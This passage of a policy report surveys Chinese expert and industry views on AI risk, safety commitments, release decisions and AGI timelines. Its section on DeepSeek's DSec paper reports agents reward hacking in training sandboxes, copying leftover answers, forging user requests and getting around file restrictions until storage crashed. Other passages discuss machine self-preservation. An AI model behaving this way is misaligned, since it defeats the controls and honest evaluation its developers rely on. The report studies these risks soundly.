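### Consciousness, and other differences from Western arguments

Several of the arguments above rely on machine "consciousness", which can sound strange to a Western safety researcher. Huang and his co-authors listed uncontrollable consciousness as a source of risk, and Zhang Bo has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". The usual Western argument doesn't require consciousness. A chess program defends its king without feeling anything, and a system could likewise resist being switched off because shutdown would interfere with its task.

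Part of the difference is vocabulary. Logogram suggests that Zhang's phrase probably refers to a machine having stable long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan, which together would make it an independent strategic actor. On that reading, he and Bengio fear much the same thing. The 2021 paper is harder to interpret this way because it sometimes uses "consciousness" to mean the ability to learn quickly from few examples, as people do, and sometimes to mean the urge to escape control.

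The choice of word still matters, because someone who expects danger only from a conscious machine might feel safe as long as philosophers and engineers agreed that no machine was conscious. The Shanghai signatories avoided this mistake by relying on observable behaviour, such as deception. Zeng also avoids it, because he thinks today's systems understand nothing at all and are dangerous partly for that reason.

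On other points, the reasoning resembles Western arguments. Wasil and Durgin quote a paper by Peking University computer scientists who argued that an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, would be catastrophic by default. They also quote Fang Binxing, who wrote in 2020 that machines which felt a need to defend their "right to survive" could end up fighting humans. Bengio makes a similar point about self-preservation, but he derives the drive to survive from whatever goal people give the machine, while Fang treats it as something AI might evolve.

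Wasil and Durgin found experts in both countries worried about the same dangers, but their method made some agreement likely. They searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to measure how many experts doubt those risks. They describe the Chinese scholars who fear an existential threat as an influential minority.

The Chinese arguments also seem to have faced less hostile questioning. Logogram says they read like ideas that haven't been through the fierce online debate that is routine among Western safety researchers. For example, a critic of the 45-degree law would ask within minutes what the units are, and an answer would make the idea far more useful to the people who test models in Zhou's own laboratory.

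## What Chinese AI companies say about risk, and what they do

Chinese companies have signed several AI safety pledges, and some have begun to delay or restrict models that are good at hacking. They publish much less than their leading American competitors about which dangers they test for and what would make them stop. Their statements about risk also vary a good deal. In September 2026, Huawei's chairman doubted that Chinese developers could yet perceive the risks that alarmed their American counterparts. The same month, engineers at DeepSeek described agents that cheated, tried to get around restrictions and crashed computers.

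### Eric Xu's case for speeding up

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on developers to coordinate and slow down the most advanced AI work. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it, and Elon Musk agreed. Five days later, at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, reporters asked Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, about the American calls to slow down.

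Xu replied that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, so they may see a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier* (2026) reports his suggestion that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until "they could also feel the risks from AI development". He also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks. Huawei published its own account of the session on 5 October. IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a Chinese news report on that account, adds that Xu contrasted American secrecy with the relative openness of Chinese models, most of which are open source.

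The first half of his answer is reasonable, because American companies keep some models to themselves and outsiders can't judge a danger they can't examine. In *‘Speed up their pace’*, Stan (2026) reported that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive these risks.

His advice doesn't follow from that. A developer can learn about a hazard from other people's reports without reproducing it. If the hazard is loss of control, the first direct experience of it may come too late to be useful. Huawei also stands to gain from faster development, since it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment this would need.

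Jensen Huang, who heads another chip seller, Nvidia, went further, telling an American conference that month that nobody in China talks about AI doom. He was wrong even about company leaders, since Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and Li Hang of ByteDance had signed the 2024 Beijing warning about existential risks.

### DeepSeek's "untrustworthy" agents

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is the last of more than a hundred authors. The paper drew attention abroad for the sentence "Agent execution is untrustworthy", which the columnist Thorbecke presented as a blunt warning. In the paper, the sentence is one of seven engineering requirements; others concern sudden surges in demand and computers that must pause halfway through a job. It means that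 agents may damage files, use up resources or interfere with other work, so the system has to contain them. It is therefore poor evidence of what Liang thinks about the future of humanity.

DeepSeek trains agents in sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments where a model can run commands and edit files. One unit of the system creates about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. A program scores each attempt at a task, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. This can lead to reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task as intended.

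Some of DeepSeek's agents searched the system's records for leftover answers or tried to forge requests from a user. Others looked online for finished versions of the software they were supposed to write. After the engineers restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and damaged the storage system so badly that it shut down. Agents also broke things by accident. During a hacking exercise, one crashed its own environment by running its attack there instead of sending it to the target.

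The engineers responded by blocking access to the records and internal channels that agents had exploited, and by limiting which websites and services each task could reach. They also put the agents that build training environments on separate accounts from those that later work in them, and cleared out leftover data so that answers would not carry over. Huang and colleagues concede that their access controls solve only part of the problem and offer no general defence against destructive behaviour. Their experiments measured speed, memory and storage but did not test the controls on agents, so they do not show how much DeepSeek's measures reduced reward hacking.

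*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's technical report on one of its models, states that its engineers "frequently observe" such attempts during training. It lists the containment of increasingly capable agents among the main bottlenecks to training at this scale.

DeepSeek has an ordinary reason to care, because a model that copies an answer hasn't learned to program. Nothing in the paper suggests that the agents had long-term plans or were trying to escape. Still, a system that looks for gaps in its restrictions because this earns a better score is a small example of what loss-of-control researchers worry about. It also weakens Xu's claim, since at least one Chinese developer could already feel some of these risks.

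### What the companies have promised

The broadest promise is the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. Seventeen companies endorsed the commitments on 24 December 2024, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu AI and MiniMax. They agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, let outsiders oversee more of their work, and support research on frontier safety, especially for agents and robots. Testing was to include red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

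None of this is enforceable, but CAICT asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, which Concordia AI took as a sign of serious intent. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry, so its request probably carries more weight in China than a similar one would elsewhere. But a company could satisfy it by describing a team, regardless of what the team had found.

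*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that CnAISDA convened a session at WAIC in July 2025 that updated the commitments, and that five more companies joined. The updated commitments include assessing how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The wording is loose enough that a company could also read it as covering fraud.

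Some of what the companies promised was already required, since public chatbots must pass a security assessment against the official list of 31 risks before launch. The state can punish a company that skips the assessment, but keeping the newer promises about frontier risk is voluntary.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI made a more demanding promise. Along with 17 other companies, they agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish frameworks explaining how they would respect them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below the thresholds. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three Chinese companies had published a framework. Eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, including at least five from other countries.

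### Release decisions and safety departments

The clearest case of a Chinese company delaying a release over a dangerous ability came on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu AI would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls.

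The two-week delay put Zhipu AI at some disadvantage, since it competes with other open-weight developers for users and attention. But the announcement, as Axios reported it, did not set a threshold, meaning a test result that would keep the weights private for longer. Delay also protects people less when a company plans to release the weights anyway, because users can then remove safeguards by retraining the model.

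The case matters more because Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines, one of which forbids AI that can carry out cyberattacks on its own. GLM-5.3 may not cross that line, since exploiting a flaw when a user asks is different from choosing targets itself. To settle the question, Zhipu AI would have to explain what would cross the line and how it tests for it, as the framework it promised in Seoul was meant to do.

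GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly a dangerous ability can improve. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Zhipu AI produced the model entirely by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2. A safety policy that called for thorough tests only for models trained from scratch would not have covered GLM-5.3.

In late October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot AI was also curbing the use of its Kimi models for cyber offence. Moonshot had already released the weights of Kimi K3, so any limits on its own service would not apply to people who had downloaded the model and ran it themselves.

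TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a new top-level unit that ranks alongside Seed, ByteDance's AI research arm, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Nearly all the work described is about data, although the unit's name and rank suggest a serious investment in safety. The unit grew out of a data team set up in 2023, and it finds, generates, cleans and grades the material on which ByteDance trains its models. Good data can make a model safer, for instance by leaving out dangerous instructions. But outsiders don't know whether the department can block a release, so they have little reason to treat it as a counterpart to the safety teams at American companies.

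The most drastic step came in July 2026, when Alibaba and then ByteDance took the agent features of their chatbots, Qwen and Doubao, offline while they worked out how to comply with new rules on AI services that imitate people. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) places the two decisions about a week apart. Large Chinese companies can evidently withdraw a popular product quickly when a regulator gives them a reason.

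### How this compares with Western safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a developer's written rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Its policy has set thresholds for abilities such as helping to build biological or nuclear weapons, and it requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies, and by December 2025 twelve companies worldwide had published one.

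Chinese developers know about these policies, but most have not written their own. In 2025, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents. Zhang and colleagues summarise the comparison as showing that American laboratories define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese ones acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation.

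Published documents may understate what companies do in private. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without releasing the results. Unpublished tests can still improve a company's decisions, but outsiders can't check whether it ignored a bad result.

The nearest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety policy came from outside the companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a risk management framework covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Under the framework, developers should add protections and oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line", and consider restricting development or release if it crosses a "red line". The two organisations intended the framework as a model for the industry, but it does not commit companies that haven't adopted it.

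Western companies' safety policies are also weaker than they look. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate, arguing in effect that one company could not solve the problem alone. It would therefore be unfair to Chinese companies to credit Western ones with every promise they have ever published. The firmer difference now is that California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it since January 2026, while China has no equivalent requirement. A developer in California that abandons its policy may therefore be breaking the law.

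In late 2026 it was probably still true that Chinese laboratories had not adopted these tests systematically, though less so for hacking. Zhipu AI tested a model before releasing its weights and explained why, Moonshot restricted Kimi, and DeepSeek wrote frankly about how its agents misbehaved. These are real changes, but each company acted case by case, and none of these measures is a published set of thresholds covering several dangers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader and less flattering impression from July. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, concluded from conversations in Shanghai that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of obeying rules and mostly did not make loss of control a priority. His sources are anonymous, and he spoke to them before the measures of August, September and October.

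### Why the gap exists

Xu's explanation is that Chinese models lag, and they do, though not by much. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* notes that DeepSeek put its own V4 model, released in April 2026, three to six months behind the leaders. An article in the American publication Lawfare cites a joint American and British evaluation that found Kimi K3 roughly equal to the best American models of about six months earlier. GLM-5.3 came even closer to the leading models on hacking.

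A gap of that size can explain why Chinese executives felt less alarm in a particular month, but not why their companies lack safety policies. Anthropic wrote its first one three years earlier, for much weaker models. In such a policy, a company decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain ability, which requires no agreement on how soon that will happen. Some of the apparent lag may also come from differences in vocabulary. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms.

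Perceiving a danger does not necessarily make a company cautious, either. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, relays a report that the April release of Anthropic's Mythos, a model capable of offensive cyberattacks, shocked people inside DeepSeek, which then raised US$7.4 billion. In June DeepSeek announced that it would at least double the size of every department, and its job advertisements suggested that it was planning a new agent with cybersecurity skills. The agent could be for defence, but DeepSeek still responded to a rival's frightening model by growing faster. That is a bad sign for Xu's hope that developers who feel the risks will know how to balance them.

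Scarce computing power is another popular explanation in China. Nearly every AI researcher the Lawfare writers met there complained of a shortage, and several people told Graylin that developers short of chips are more likely to cut corners on testing. The shortage is real. Even Huawei says it cannot make enough equipment to meet domestic demand. But people who want the United States to relax its export controls have a reason to describe more chips as a safety measure, and developers could just as easily use extra chips to train larger models. The shortage also can't explain the missing documents, since writing down a threshold takes almost no computing power. DeepSeek already runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, some of them for hacking exercises, so it has much of the infrastructure that serious tests of agents would need.

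Commercial pressure explains more. Graylin and colleagues describe weak domestic revenue from text-based AI services and growing dependence on customers abroad. A company in that position has few resources to spare for work that delays a release. But American companies also face heavy pressure, and several published policies anyway. DeepSeek also fits this explanation poorly. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, so it should be freer than its rivals to publish its risk evaluations, but it has reportedly kept them private.

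The best-supported explanation is that Chinese companies let the state define safety. They already have to register models and pass official tests, and they told Graylin that they find the existing rules burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Companies therefore have good reason to assign their safety staff to the official list of risks. They may also hesitate to publish evidence that their own models could help a hacker or a terrorist, because the regulator that decides whether a model can launch might be the first to read it. This motive is a guess, but it fits DeepSeek's reported decision to test for such dangers and keep the results private.

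This explanation is incomplete, because Chinese rules did not prevent Zhipu AI, MiniMax or 01.AI from publishing the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Domestic regulation is a poor excuse for breaking that promise. The explanation does, however, suggest that new regulation would change their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators register a model only if its developer has a frontier safety policy and the model has passed tests for catastrophic risks. Companies would almost certainly respond to such a requirement, given how quickly Alibaba and ByteDance took their agents offline.

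## When Chinese experts expect human-level AI

Chinese experts who rank loss of control low may do so because they expect AGI to be far off, not necessarily because they doubt the danger. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 can take loss of control as seriously as a developer who expects it in three years and has to prepare now, but still put fraud or cyberattacks first because there seem to be two decades left to work on it. Zhang Bo reasoned similarly in a January 2026 speech at Tsinghua, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in translation in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. He said that people most fear machines becoming conscious, but that those who run companies "may not need to think that far ahead", though he still wanted them to consider alignment and governance.

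### Forecasts and definitions

Few prominent people in China have put a year on AGI, and those who discuss its arrival mean different things by it.

| Speaker | When | Expectation | What the speaker meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun, BAAI | 2024 | In about 20 years | AI that perceives the world as people do, can do anything they can, and is orders of magnitude faster |
| Robin Li, Baidu | 2024 | More than ten years away | AI smarter than humans |
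| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | September 2025 | A certainty, with no date | Human-level general cognitive abilities |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu AI | September 2025 | By 2030, ahead of people in some respects and far behind in many | Superintelligence, a term he finds too vague to date |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua | March 2026 | By about 2035, possibly more robots than people | Not a forecast of AGI |

Huang's date has hardly changed. Logogram traces it to his 2015 article, in which he expected AGI to run on analogue hardware and thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He may have kept a similar estimate since ChatGPT because he foresaw such progress, or because he rarely revises his forecasts. His definition of AGI goes well beyond matching people, so he could also expect AGI in a weaker sense well before 2045.

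Robin Li made his forecast in Paris. NBC Bay Area noted that it contrasted with Elon Musk's prediction that AGI would arrive by 2026. Li has also said that nobody yet knows how to reach that level of intelligence. His company, Baidu, was among the first in China to release a chatbot, so he had little commercial reason to play the technology down.

Wu, whose company sells the computing power he says AGI will need, has changed his description of AGI several times. In early 2025 he said it would perform more than 80% of human capabilities and, because wages make up half of the world's economic output, would create the largest industry in the world. By September, according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he described its goal as freeing people from 80% of routine work. ChinaTalk (2025) called his speech that month the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.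 *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) reports that at Wuzhen in November he described AGI as already a present reality. Alibaba's models improved that year, but a good part of the change from "a certainty" to "a present reality" probably came from a looser definition.

Zhang Peng was more careful, telling reporters in Reuters' *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* that people reach different conclusions when they discuss the subject. His answer has held up well because a single date hides the fact that AI already does some things better than any person and other things badly.

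Other company leaders describe AGI as a goal without giving a date. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared reaching it to the Long March, the Communist army's gruelling retreat of the 1930s. Yang's mention of ten years is compatible with almost any forecast of when AGI will arrive.

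Zhang Ya-Qin's numbers are not a timeline for human-level AI, though they are easy to mistake for one. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that he also hoped for a two-day working week in about ten years, with no loss of pay. That would take enormous progress in automation, but he did not say that it required AGI. He has also signed warnings about extinction and a call to ban superintelligence, so a cheerful interview about robots is poor evidence that someone isn't worried about AI risk.

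Some writers decline to give a date. Yang Yanqing of ShanghaiTech University and An Xu, a commentator on AI, define superintelligence as AI that consistently outperforms organisations of tens of thousands of top experts in almost every field. In Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* they report that researchers see little scientific value in predicting exactly when it will arrive and consider better safety evaluations more urgent. They have a point about precision, but a government deciding how much to spend on those evaluations still needs a rough idea of whether superintelligence is five years away or thirty.

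### The AGI-Next summit

Zhang Bo gave his speech at the end of AGI-Next, a one-day summit that Tsinghua and Zhipu AI hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The speakers included Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's founder and chief scientist; Yang Zhilin; Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models; and Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent and joined the panel remotely. Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology was also on the panel, but DeepSeek sent nobody to the summit.

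Chinese open-weight models had done very well over the previous year, but the mood was less triumphant than outsiders might have expected. Tang warned that the gap with the United States "might still be widening", because American companies keep most of their large models closed and open releases make Chinese developers feel better than they should. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported that the speakers broadly agreed the gap was wide and could grow.

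Lin blamed a shortage of computing power. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much as China, and said American laboratories used a huge amount of theirs for next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. When the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin said 20% and called that very optimistic.

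Yao thought the probability "quite high", provided China solved its problems with chipmaking machines and found business customers willing to pay. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* credits him with a forecast that China would catch up in three to five years, but in the transcript that period comes from the moderator's question. He was more worried about culture. He said Chinese teams can reproduce a method within months once someone has proved it works, but too few people will bet on an unproven one.

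The speakers also discussed what might follow the two methods behind recent progress, training on huge amounts of text and then reinforcement learning. Tang was confident that a new paradigm would appear in 2026, perhaps in memory or in continual learning, where a model keeps learning after training ends. He argued that scaling still brought gains, but that a company might now spend one or two billion and get little in return, so researchers had reason to look for more efficient methods. Lin expected a breakthrough in memory to take at least another year. He thought the technology improves steadily, though people experience it as a series of leaps.

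Yao thought that self-learning had already begun. He said Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project. He expected the change to be gradual, and asked what would convince people if a company announced a self-learning system. Tang had not specified what evidence would confirm his prediction for 2026, so it is hard to say whether it came true.

None of the main speakers gave a date for AGI, despite the event's name. Yang Zhilin came closest to discussing whether to build AGI. He quoted an exchange with his company's model, Kimi, to the effect that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress.

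### The case against large language models

People who doubt that AGI is near often doubt that large language models can lead to it. These models learn statistical relationships between words, or parts of words, from vast amounts of text and use them to predict what comes next. Several Chinese scientists argue that this approach cannot lead to general intelligence, or cannot do so on its own.

One objection is that a language model doesn't store facts separately from its predictions of plausible text, so it can produce a false statement in the same way as a true one. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, adds that such models reason poorly and can't identify when or why they are wrong.

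Another problem is that a model normally stops learning when its training ends. Further training can erase some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. People learn all the time, usually from far fewer examples and with far less energy.

Another objection is that text is a poor substitute for the world. Tang has argued that human-level AI must be "embodied", meaning that it learns by acting in an environment. Zhang Ya-Qin wants to combine language models with models of physical laws. Huang sees three routes to AGI (large models, robots that learn by trial and error, and imitation of the brain) and thinks it will depend on combining them. That may help explain his late forecast for AGI, since it would require progress in all three.

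Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, rejects large models most firmly. He compares China's achievements in large models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He wants an AI that sets its own tasks and acts on built-in values instead of patterns in data. In an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he said that most people at companies who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise money. He calls his own candidate, Tong Tong, the first AGI agent. It is a simulated child that began in a small virtual room with some toys and later moved on to an apartment, a kindergarten and a town.

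Zhu is right that the term attracts investors. But he has a stake in the argument too, because he founded his institute on the premise that large models are a dead end. An agent that does chores in a virtual flat is very far from AGI by any definition in the table above.

In the CSET study *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected many of these criticisms. They first reviewed public statements by leading scientists and by national and city governments. They then searched CSET's database, in Chinese and English, for papers since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and large language models and had mainly Chinese authors. They found about 35 papers this way and 43 more through web searches. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic. An expert read the remaining 63 and picked out 24 that addressed weaknesses keeping large models from reaching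 general AI.

Hannas and colleagues concluded that an influential part of China's AI community doubts that language models alone will lead to general AI. They warned that American companies had put nearly all their money into one method while China supported several. They suggested this could give China an advantage, as early state investment had in solar panels.

The first conclusion is sound, but the study can't show how common the doubts are, because its 24 papers are chosen examples. Zhu co-wrote six of them. Others describe ordinary engineering, such as a more efficient way to adapt a model or a faster chip, and someone who fixes a flaw in language models doesn't necessarily think they are a dead end. Tang, for example, appears among the critics, although he builds language models for a living and said that scaling "still has a long way to go".

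### "The road to AGI may have been wrong from the start"

In a 2026 essay, Wang Peng, a senior expert at Tencent's research institute, broadened the technical doubts into an attack on the reliance on large language models, which he calls "not a scientific choice but a narrative choice". Qian translated the essay without Wang's permission in *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*.

In his account, OpenAI's founders acted out of fear that a rival would get there first, and persuaded investors and governments that ever-larger models were the only way. Google DeepMind had been building smaller, specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Once OpenAI's models succeeded, other companies had to follow, whatever their scientists believed, because any that stayed out would have lost money and staff to those that joined in.

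Wang relies mainly on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, citing him on four weaknesses of current models: they can't plan over long periods, keep learning, or show real creativity, and their abilities are so uneven that nobody can predict where they will fail. Wang also says the computing power used to train leading models has doubled every three or four months while energy supply grows linearly, so even China's enormous dams and solar farms can't keep up. He adds that poorly paid workers in Kenya and communities short of water are harmed in ways that users never see.

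The account of competition is persuasive, and it applies to Wang's own employer, which also builds large models. But companies also had a good reason to copy OpenAI, since its models worked.

The energy argument proves less than Wang thinks. Doubling every four months would multiply demand about two million times in seven years. No power grid could supply that, so growth will have to slow well before then. This is a good reason to expect slower scaling, but it doesn't show that scaling will slow before AGI is reached, especially if researchers find methods that need less power. Wang replies that cheaper computing only increases demand. That may be true of total use, but we can infer little from it about how much a particular level of ability costs.

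Hassabis's views also fit Wang's argument poorly. Wang paraphrases him as saying that the crucial capabilities "may not" lie further along the present path, then restates this as a definite claim that the path doesn't lead to AGI. Wang also reports that Hassabis expects AGI in five to eight years, sooner than Huang or Robin Li does.

### How the objections look in December 2026

The criticism that AI systems reason poorly has become the least convincing. By the end of 2026, they had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs are hard to explain if language models can only recombine what they have read.

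Long-term planning has also improved. LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026) reports the company's announcement that Qwen3.8-Max had spent a month improving itself in fully automated runs. The model designed training procedures, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors over 33 cycles. Its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45.

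This also weakens the objection about continual learning. Each version of a model may be fixed, but if it can help train the next one, the series keeps learning. Tang described a smaller example in September. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash took two weeks to improve the software it runs on and roughly tripled the amount of work the system could handle. Tang wrote that Zhipu AI was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop already exists".

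By his account, the agents usually got stuck because they didn't know why a change had made things worse, rather than because they couldn't write code. Engineers had to build quick, precise tests to identify the cause. People still set the goals and reviewed every risky change. A model that depends on such tests may do much worse in fields where nobody can check an answer easily.

The objections about the physical world and uneven abilities have held up better. Mathematics and software suit language models because a computer can check the results. A model that succeeds there may not be able to run a chemistry laboratory or look after a patient. Lin pointed out at AGI-Next that drug research still has to wait for physical experiments. So people who define AGI as matching humans at nearly everything can still reasonably expect it to take a long time.

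Many critics said that language models *by themselves* would not be enough. Today's best systems add reinforcement learning, tools and long working memories, so both sides can say they were right. Zhu made a stronger claim, that expanding existing large models cannot produce general AI, and the evidence since then counts against it. The suggestion that China's more varied research would give it an advantage has not come true so far either, and the Chinese system that most alarmed American observers in 2026, GLM-5.3, is a large language model.

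Tang's emphasis has shifted. In July he announced a new plan for AGI research to his staff (TechNode, *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research*, 2026). By November he was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026). If he is right about the path, AGI could arrive sooner than a forecast based on steady progress would suggest, and people would have less time to notice mistakes.

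### Is China racing to AGI?

American executives often justify developing AI quickly by saying that China is racing to build AGI first. In early 2025, ChinaTalk examined this claim through a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic.

As evidence of policymakers' views, the believer cited the government's 2017 plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, also called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". The sceptic pointed out that the *People's Daily* later explained the phrase in the second, more modest sense. The industry ministry then listed the subject for funding alongside the metaverse, with plans for data centres of only 1,024 chips. Regulators also made Baidu wait months before releasing its chatbot to the public, which suggests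 that the government was not in a hurry.

From industry, believers could cite Liang and Yang Zhilin, and sceptics could cite Robin Li and the start-up 01.AI, which had pulled back from building its own foundation models.

Both sides cited the same investments. Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan, about US$52 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on all capital projects in the previous decade. That is about US$17.5 billion a year, whereas Amazon alone spent US$77.8 billion in 2024. The Bank of China had announced a trillion yuan for AI over five years, for areas including chips, robots and low-flying aircraft. The sceptic added that China had plenty of AI chips but scattered them among small clusters, and that no investor believed in AGI enough to bring them together.

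ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won, above all on government policy, but said that a change of tone combined with a concentration of resources would be a reason to reconsider. Qian later added evidence for the sceptic in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*. The Chinese online community "Way to AGI" claims eight million members, yet Qian found only two articles on its site that discussed AGI as a concept. Most of the rest taught people how to use AI tools and make money from them. This shows how loosely people in China use the term "AGI", but hobbyists don't decide what Zhipu AI or DeepSeek builds.

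Since then, the evidence about companies has shifted in the believer's favour. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap on self-improving AI. In September, Zhipu AI raised 33.5 billion yuan and assigned 60% of it to recursive self-improvement. It plans to have models generate their own training data, build training tasks and improve the systems they run on. Its service already runs on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. The sceptic had said nobody in China was attempting that scale, but was talking about building new models, whereas this cluster answers users' requests. Alibaba was training Qwen 4, planned later models with five to ten trillion parameters, and wanted more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032.

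CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) covers "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by researchers from leading universities and technology companies.

jacquesthibs suggests that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That would matter for risk, because a machine that levels off at human ability is much less frightening than one that keeps going. Wu doesn't fit the description, though. He named superintelligence as the goal in 2025, and the last of his three stages towards it is a system that improves itself, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025).

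The evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI remains weak. Xi's government wants AI throughout the economy and supports the companies that build it, but there is no public sign of a national project to reach AGI first. *Qiushi*'s November warning about an "intelligence explosion" shows that people near the top of the Party have considered very powerful AI, but not that they are hurrying to build it. Some Chinese companies are racing, with less money and fewer chips than their American rivals, but their government mostly wants something else from AI. Americans who speed up because "China" is racing should be clear about whether they mean the companies or the state.

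### How Western forecasts compare

Leaders of American laboratories tend to give earlier dates and to give them more often. Sam Altman said in September 2025 that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Hassabis's estimate of five to eight years would put AGI in the early 2030s. The Anthropic researchers who warned of catastrophe within the decade must expect very powerful systems before then.

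But Western experts disagree by decades too. Some academics expect human-level AI around the middle of the century, close to Huang's date of 2045. Others share Zhu's doubts about the method. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that models like ChatGPT would never reach human intelligence. The difference between Chinese and Western company leaders is more noticeable. Altman and Musk name years, while Liang, Yang Zhilin and Wu mostly describe human-level AI as a goal without giving a date.

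Incentives may explain part of this. An American founder who promises AGI soon can raise tens of billions of dollars, whereas Liang has complained that Chinese investors want quick returns. Regulators might also ask a Chinese executive who predicted superintelligence by 2028 what the company planned to do with it. A Chinese founder who gives no date may still expect AGI soon. Confident American predictions can also be badly wrong, and Musk's was for 2026, which has less than a month left.

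## What surveys and interviews have found

The forecasts and warnings described so far come from a few prominent people who chose to speak. A survey can show how common their views are if it reaches the right people and they answer honestly. Most surveys of Chinese opinion on AI risk reached students or people who came across a link on social media. The larger studies of AI researchers included some from China but were not designed to describe Chinese opinion.

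### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

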